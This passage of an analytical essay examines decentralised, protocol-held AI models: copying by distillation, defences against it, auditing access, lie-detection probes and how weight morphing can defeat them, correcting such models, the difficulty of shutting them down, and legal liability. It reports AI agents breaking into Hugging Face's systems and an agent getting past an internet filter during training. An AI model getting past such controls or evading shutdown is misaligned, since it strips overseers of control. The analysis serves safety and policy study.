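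The network would be paying the node for its work throughout. The collector needs no false accounts and sends no unusual prompts, and nobody else can see that the node is keeping a file.

A last-stage node can start collecting outputs to copy the model during training, before the model has customers. In Pluralis-8B, each of the 16 last-stage nodes handled an average of 31 billion training tokens and calculated the model's predictions for them. Predictions from early in the run would be poor training data for a copy, but those from the end would be nearly as good as the finished model's. Outsiders couldn't collect any of these predictions in that run because Pluralis kept the last stage for itself.

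A copier who only listens to customers' traffic can't choose the prompts. This may matter little if the copier wants to win those customers, since the prompts show what they ask for. The copier can buy queries to cover anything the prompts miss.

A network could give both end stages to trusted operators, or require trusted hardware there. This would keep the probabilities from everyone else. But with the compression, nodes at the middle stages could still collect text to train on.

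### Defences without a central operator

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports the best results so far for a defence in daily use. Early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. The Tribune lists the main parts: limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract that data, and bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

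Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, a service with five million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block up to 5,000 of them. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* adds that legitimate customers may have to pay for blocked requests, that several developers had to change their software, and that Anthropic gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The results come from internal evaluations, and Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold. The exchanges that get through may also still be useful to a copier. If 1% of 16 million got through, that would be 160,000, slightly more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

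These methods depend on one organisation that sees all the traffic and can refuse customers, so a network without one would have trouble using any of them.

An imitator has to pay for access credentials, but people can resell them, so the network can't identify who ends up using them. At $20 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens would cost $640,000, which would stop a hobbyist but is unlikely to stop a company.

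Rate limits have to apply to a person or an account, so imitators can avoid them by spreading queries across many accounts. In Anthropic's February figures, 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so a limit low enough to hinder copying would also restrict ordinary customers. One reseller managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Accounts would be even easier to replace in a network that accepts anonymous payment.

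Detecting a campaign spread over many accounts requires comparing their prompts, timing and payments. A single node receives only a fraction of the requests. The nodes could pool their records, but the pooled prompts and answers would be the dataset an imitator wants.

Nodes could run a classifier on each request separately. But if the network's code were public, imitators could download the classifier and test prompts until they found some that it accepted. The network's operators would also have to agree on what to do with suspicious requests. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Anthropic's Fable model passes them to a weaker model and notifies the user. A network would need to host a second model to do the same.

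The network could also alter its outputs. The simplest change is to return only text, which takes almost no work but deprives customers of the probabilities. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the text itself. It uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate which plausible tokens would harm a student most, and makes the teacher choose those more often. A stronger setting hurts the student more but also makes the answers worse. Each token takes two extra runs of the stand-in, so a 3-billion-weight stand-in would add about 9% to the computation of a 70-billion-weight teacher.

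Neither change works against the operator of a last-stage node, who has the probabilities before the network alters them. These defences might still be worth using against outside customers, because imitators look for the easiest target. IBTimes UK cites sources who claim that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI, whose defences were looser.

### An equivalent copy and a good-enough one

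To apply the excludability ratio to the earlier example of a $500 million model, suppose the network trained it on 20 trillion tokens. One imitator wants a model specialized in a field such as programming, and trains a free 70-billion-weight model on 32 billion tokens of the network's output. Another wants a full equivalent, and trains a new model of the original size on 2 trillion tokens, a tenth of the original number. That fraction is a guess, because nobody has measured how many tokens a full equivalent needs at this scale.

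| Copy | Cost of the outputs | Cost of training the student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, buying the outputs | $640,000 | $28,000 | 0.001 |
| Specialist, saving them at a last-stage node | Almost nothing | $28,000 | Under 0.0001 |
| Full equivalent, buying the outputs | $40 million | $50 million | 0.18 |
| Full equivalent, saving them at the nodes | Almost nothing | $50 million | 0.10 |

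The specialist's training cost assumes GPUs at $3 an hour that each perform 400 trillion operations per second. A real project would also pay for failed attempts and salaries, but even if the total were ten times as high, the specialist trained on bought outputs would cost only about 1% as much as the original.

If the student needed all 20 trillion tokens to match the original model fully, the outputs alone would cost $400 million. That is nearly as much as the training, so the imitator would do better to repeat the original run. Collecting outputs at the nodes removes most of this cost but is slow. The example network takes 200 days to process two trillion tokens, and the imitator would need access to every last-stage node to collect them all in that time.

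Strictly, the specialist doesn't belong in the table, because a model that is good at programming and mediocre at everything else isn't an equivalent copy. But it could still take the network's customers who are programmers. If it cost $7 million and captured 5% of the $600 million the network hoped to earn, the copier would be $23 million ahead. The excludability ratio could stay at 0.18 even as specialists took the network's customers one group at a time.

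Commercial developers face the same threat and can respond by releasing a better model before the copies catch up. A network could do this too, but it would have to find hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing each time.

The price of a specialist also depends on whether imitators can start from a free model. If companies stop releasing free models, as Long expects, imitators would have to pay for their own, and distillation would become much more expensive.

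A network's model is easier to imitate if its architecture and data are public. A student with the same vocabulary as the teacher can learn directly from the teacher's probabilities; otherwise, the imitator has to convert them first. A student with the same layers can also include any real shards the imitator holds. For example, a participant running the last stage could freeze that stage's weights and train the rest. The imitator can also use the training data to write prompts on subjects the teacher was trained on, and so avoid paying for answers it would get wrong. The network could hide the architecture and data from the public, but not from its participants, whose nodes need the architecture to run their stages and the text for the compression.

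## Auditing, correcting and stopping a model that no one holds

If nobody has a model's weights, safety researchers and regulators don't have them either. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, morphing, prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help someone host a harmful service "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis".

How much control is lost depends on what someone needs to do with the model.

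| Task | Company-held model | Published weights | Protocol-held model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test its behaviour | The company, its customers and auditors it admits | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone who buys access |
| Inspect weights or activations | The company and auditors it admits | Anyone | Each participant for their own stage; the whole model only if every stage cooperates |
| Change it | The company | Anyone, but only in their own copy | The holders of a stage for a small change; every stage for full retraining |
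| Withdraw it | The company, unless the weights have leaked | Nobody, once others have copies | All holders of any one stage, if they leave together and no backup remains |

### Audits that need internal access

In a black-box audit, the auditor sends inputs to a model and studies its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access. A network gives that access to anyone with a credential, and no company can shut out a tester whose findings it dislikes.

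Many auditing techniques need more than black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts them by the access they require. The last column of the table below shows how that list applies to a pipeline.

| Technique | What the auditor needs | Who could supply it in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | Answers | Any customer |
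| Attacks guided by token probabilities | Probabilities | A last-stage node |
| Attacks guided by gradients | Backward signals that reach the prompt | One node from every stage |
| Interpreting or altering activations | Activations, and sometimes weights | Nodes at the stage concerned |
| Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities | A copy whose weights can change | Spare replicas of every stage |
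| Reviewing data and methods | Data, code and documents | Anyone, if the recipe is public |

An auditor can use gradients to find which changes to a prompt would make a failure more likely, without relying on trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to reveal abilities that safety training has only hidden, since a few harmful examples can undo most of that training. This test is less urgent for a model that customers can't fine-tune, but it becomes important again if someone steals the weights.

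In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measure how much internal access helps auditors. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied the probe's size, the number of queries, and how many of the model's layers the probe had access to.

The probe needed little more than a classifier's outputs to estimate how differently the classifier treats two groups. It did no better than chance at detecting a developer who reports the model's response to a different input when it had only the final prediction, but it improved with access to more layers.

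The third audit used probes to detect lies by four open language models. The score is the chance that a probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal activations, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts plus activations from near the model's output, and 0.98 with all 3,000 transcripts and those activations. Adding activations from deeper inside the model barely improved the average. In a network, a single cooperative node at the last stage could therefore supply most of what this audit needs.

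The probes were much worse at recognising kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With all the data and layers, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Internal access would help a network's auditors, but probes like these could easily miss a new form of deception.

Company-held models don't automatically get better audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders' access still depends on what developers choose to allow. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

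Still, those researchers had only one company to negotiate with. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that an outside investigator who wants more than inputs and outputs needs help from whoever holds the model. In a network, the investigator could need help from hundreds of people in different countries, each with part of the logs.

### Joint audits of a morphed model

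Long and colleagues suggest that participants with different interests monitor the model together and keep public records of its behaviour. They don't set out a procedure, but a pipeline can already do most of what one would require. An auditor could submit a prompt and a measure of failure. The nodes would pass activations forward and error signals back, as they do in training, until the first stage had the gradient for the prompt, and no node would have to reveal its weights.

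Casper and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "de facto white-box" access, because the auditor can run internal tests but can't copy the model. They consider how to make such access flexible, thorough and secure at once an open research problem. A network would also have to check that its nodes didn't send false results, perhaps by giving the same prompt to several replicas and comparing their outputs.

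Morphing can also cause a probe fitted to one set of activations to fail after the next change. Suppose a probe multiplies two activations by 3 and −1, adds the results, and flags a reply as a lie if the total is positive. A reply with activations (2, 1) gives a total of 5, so the probe flags it. If morphing rotates the activations 90 degrees anticlockwise, the same reply produces (−1, 2) and a total of −5, so the probe no longer flags it.

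A node at that boundary can fix the probe by turning it too. The weights (3, −1) become (1, 3), and the total is 5 again. But if the nodes published each new version, they would show everyone how one direction in the activations had turned. At a width of 2,048, anyone with two versions of each of 2,048 independent probes could calculate the whole bridge matrix. Some interpretability tools use thousands of directions, so the nodes would have to keep these tools private and publish only the scores.

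Auditors could avoid the problem by probing a layer's internal units instead. The layer's first matrix cancels the rotation, so these units have the same values before and after a morphing step. A probe fitted to them should keep working, though it would have to run on a node at that stage. This follows from the algebra but still needs testing on a real model.

Audits can also make a model easier to steal. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that activations and gradients make a model easier to reverse-engineer. If the 3,000 transcripts in the lie test averaged 500 tokens, an auditor would collect activations for 1.5 million tokens. The earlier estimate, based on Shi and Fu's experiments, suggests that copying a five-layer stage would take far more, 250 million tokens. An audit of this size at one boundary therefore seems fairly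 safe, but permanent access on both sides of a stage would give the auditor the inputs and outputs needed to copy it.

### Correcting the model

A company can replace a faulty model on all its servers. A network has to get the correction onto machines it doesn't control.

A network might not need to retrain the whole model to fix a small fault. Long describes how Petals, the volunteer system for running models, lets people attach adapters, small add-ons that change a model's behaviour without changing its main weights. A network could send an adapter to all the nodes at one stage. But if only seven of the stage's ten replicas installed it and requests took random routes, 30% of answers would still come from the uncorrected model.

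One dishonest node could also install an adapter that weakens the model's safeguards, which would affect about a tenth of the answers. Spot checks might catch it, so the network needs a way to distinguish approved changes from tampering. Retraining the whole model would require every stage to take part, and anyone who disagreed could keep the old weights.

### The No-Off Problem

Long calls the difficulty of shutting down such a model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main long-term risk of his proposal. A few people can cut the power to a company's servers, but a model spread across a network keeps running as long as enough nodes remain to hold all its parts. Long adds that a capable model might persuade people to contribute more machines.

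He writes that all participants would have to withdraw within a short time, but this is too pessimistic. A pipeline also stops if a single stage loses all its nodes. If each holder leaves with probability v, independently of the others, the chance of stopping a model with S stages and R replicas is:

1 − (1 − vᴿ)ˢ

The table gives the results for 32 stages.

| Share of holders who leave | Chance of stopping with 10 replicas | With 100 replicas |
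|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Practically zero |
| 70% | 60% | Practically zero |
| 80% | 97% | Practically zero |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 0.08% |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 17% |

These figures assume nobody refills the empty stage from a backup. Extra replicas, which make plain weights easier to steal, also make the model harder to stop. A partial walkout would still reduce harm, because a network that lost 90% of its nodes could serve far fewer people.

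Holders may not want to leave while the model is earning money. If the network divides each day's payments among the nodes that serve the model, every departure raises the income of those who stay. New holders may then join to replace those who left.

The decision to stop is much simpler for one company, as OpenAI showed in September 2026. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* reports that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI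 shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* said the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI didn't need permission from hundreds of hardware owners to do any of this. It could also have chosen to continue, so central control makes a shutdown possible but not certain.

Long sees one emergency measure for a network that won't stop its own training. If the network only spot-checks its nodes' work, outsiders could spend a lot of money to join and disrupt the run with bad contributions. This would fail if the network could check all the work efficiently, and governments might then have to cut the physical connections. However, Long and colleagues rely on work verification to protect morphed weights, so a network that protected its weights well would be harder to disrupt.

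Disruption is a poor safety measure. A competitor could use it against a harmless model, and it can't damage the weights of a model that has finished training. A disrupter could still spoil that model's answers by sending false activations, but only while it kept nodes in the network.

### Whether openness and shared control reduce the risk

Long argues that these networks would nevertheless make advanced AI safer overall, because their public design and data free users from the risk of dangerous behaviour that somebody planted or that emerged unnoticed. Public data does help auditors trace problems, but people can still overlook serious ones. Casper and colleagues cite reviews that found hateful and child-abuse material in training datasets that many developers had already used. Nobody can predict everything a model will learn from trillions of tokens, and publishing the design and data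 wouldn't reveal that a participant had sent false gradients.

Long also expects shared governance to stop any one actor from removing safeguards. That would protect the model if the rules work, but requiring agreement can delay a repair as well as a harmful change. He concedes that people with more computing power would have more influence, so a data-centre owner might control the votes. Someone who bought up tradable ownership credentials might also control them.

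Long also hopes that cooperation would ease the race between AI companies, because a network could gather more computing power than any one of them. There is little sign of this yet. Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs have used about a thousandth of the compute behind leading models, which gives those companies no reason to join. Long suggests that smaller countries could contribute hardware and gain a say in a model they couldn't afford alone, but a government with a 2% share couldn't make the model follow its laws.

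His best argument is that nobody could copy the weights and fine-tune them for harmful purposes. Published weights offer no such protection, and no one can recall them. The protection disappears if a coalition pools its shards or trains substitutes for missing ones. A coalition that did this secretly would have a model that no auditor knew about. Customers could also misuse the original model through ordinary queries, which a network without a central operator would struggle to block.

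### Who the law would hold responsible

The EU AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as any person, public authority, agency or "other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

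A company that organised the training and sold access would fit this definition well. It is much less clear who would fit it if one group writes the software, hundreds of others train the model, and the nodes sell access automatically. "Other body" might cover the network as a whole, but a regulator would still need somebody to answer its questions and pay its fines. Treating every node operator as a provider would give a person with one gaming GPU duties for a model they can't inspect.

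New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the Act defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model, and whether a model counts as frontier depends partly on the computing used. Each participant in a network trains only a shard, so the definition could cover the organiser, all the participants together, or perhaps nobody.

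Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says extra duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which it describes as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. If a network took in $600 million a year and paid it directly to 320 equal owners, each would receive about $1.9 million, so none would reach the threshold unless the law counted their income together. The maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones would be small for the network but ruinous for many individual owners.

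New York's disclosure rule is especially ill-suited to a model whose ownership can be traded. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model "in whole or in part" in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement whenever ownership of the model is transferred. One node in New York might count as operating part of the model, and if each credential sale counted as a transfer, the network might need a new statement every few minutes.

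Enforcement would be difficult even with a clear definition. Epoch AI notes that rules that rely on finding large data centres can't be enforced on models trained without them. The public runs so far have been small enough that this hardly matters, but it would matter for a network training a frontier model.

### Ways to make a network stoppable

The simplest remedy is an emergency vote. The standard software could shut down each node when enough owners voted to stop the model, but an owner could alter the software and keep running. If 90% of owners complied, a 32-stage network with ten replicas of each stage would almost certainly stop, while one with 100 replicas of each stage almost certainly wouldn't. Owners would also have a reason to vote against a shutdown, because it would end their income from the network.

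Expiring permits would make the model stop unless people actively agreed to keep it running. Each node would need a new permit every day, and honest nodes would refuse to exchange data with any node that lacked one. Pluralis' Authorizer already decides which nodes can join, so a similar service could issue the permits. Holders who ignored the rule could keep the model running among themselves, but they would need at least one node at every stage.

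No single organisation would have to control the permits. The network could split the signing key into nine secret shares, each held by a different party, and require five of them for each renewal. Any five holders could then stop the model by refusing, because only four shares would be left. If each renewal needed eight shares, two refusals would be enough, but two lost shares would also shut down a harmless model.

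Permits do little to restrain altered software unless something else enforces them. Trusted hardware could keep a node's weights encrypted and unlock them only with a valid permit, as long as the node's owner couldn't break the protection. Alternatively, accountable operators could hold every replica of one stage. Pluralis did this with Pluralis-8B and could have ended the run by switching off the eight machines at the first stage.

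A reserved stage is probably the more dependable switch, because the other nodes can't run the model without it. Participants who wanted to continue would have to train a replacement. Reserving a stage gives a small group the power to shut down a model everyone has invested in, which is what many supporters of decentralised training want to avoid. Key holders would have similar power over honest nodes, but less over nodes determined to defy them.

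Governments could also require the people who serve the model to, for example, install approved corrections, keep records and disconnect when a court orders it. If half the holders lived in countries that enforced such an order, a network with ten replicas of each stage would have only a 3% chance of stopping. If 80% did, the chance would be 97%. A country could get a more reliable way to stop the model by requiring every replica of one stage to stay within its borders, although other countries might then refuse to depend on the model.

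Hobbyists would struggle to meet these duties, so the rules might leave only professional data centres in the network. Authorities could instead start with the businesses that sell credentials or exchange them for money. Cutting off payment would still let nodes run, but their owners would have to pay for the electricity themselves.
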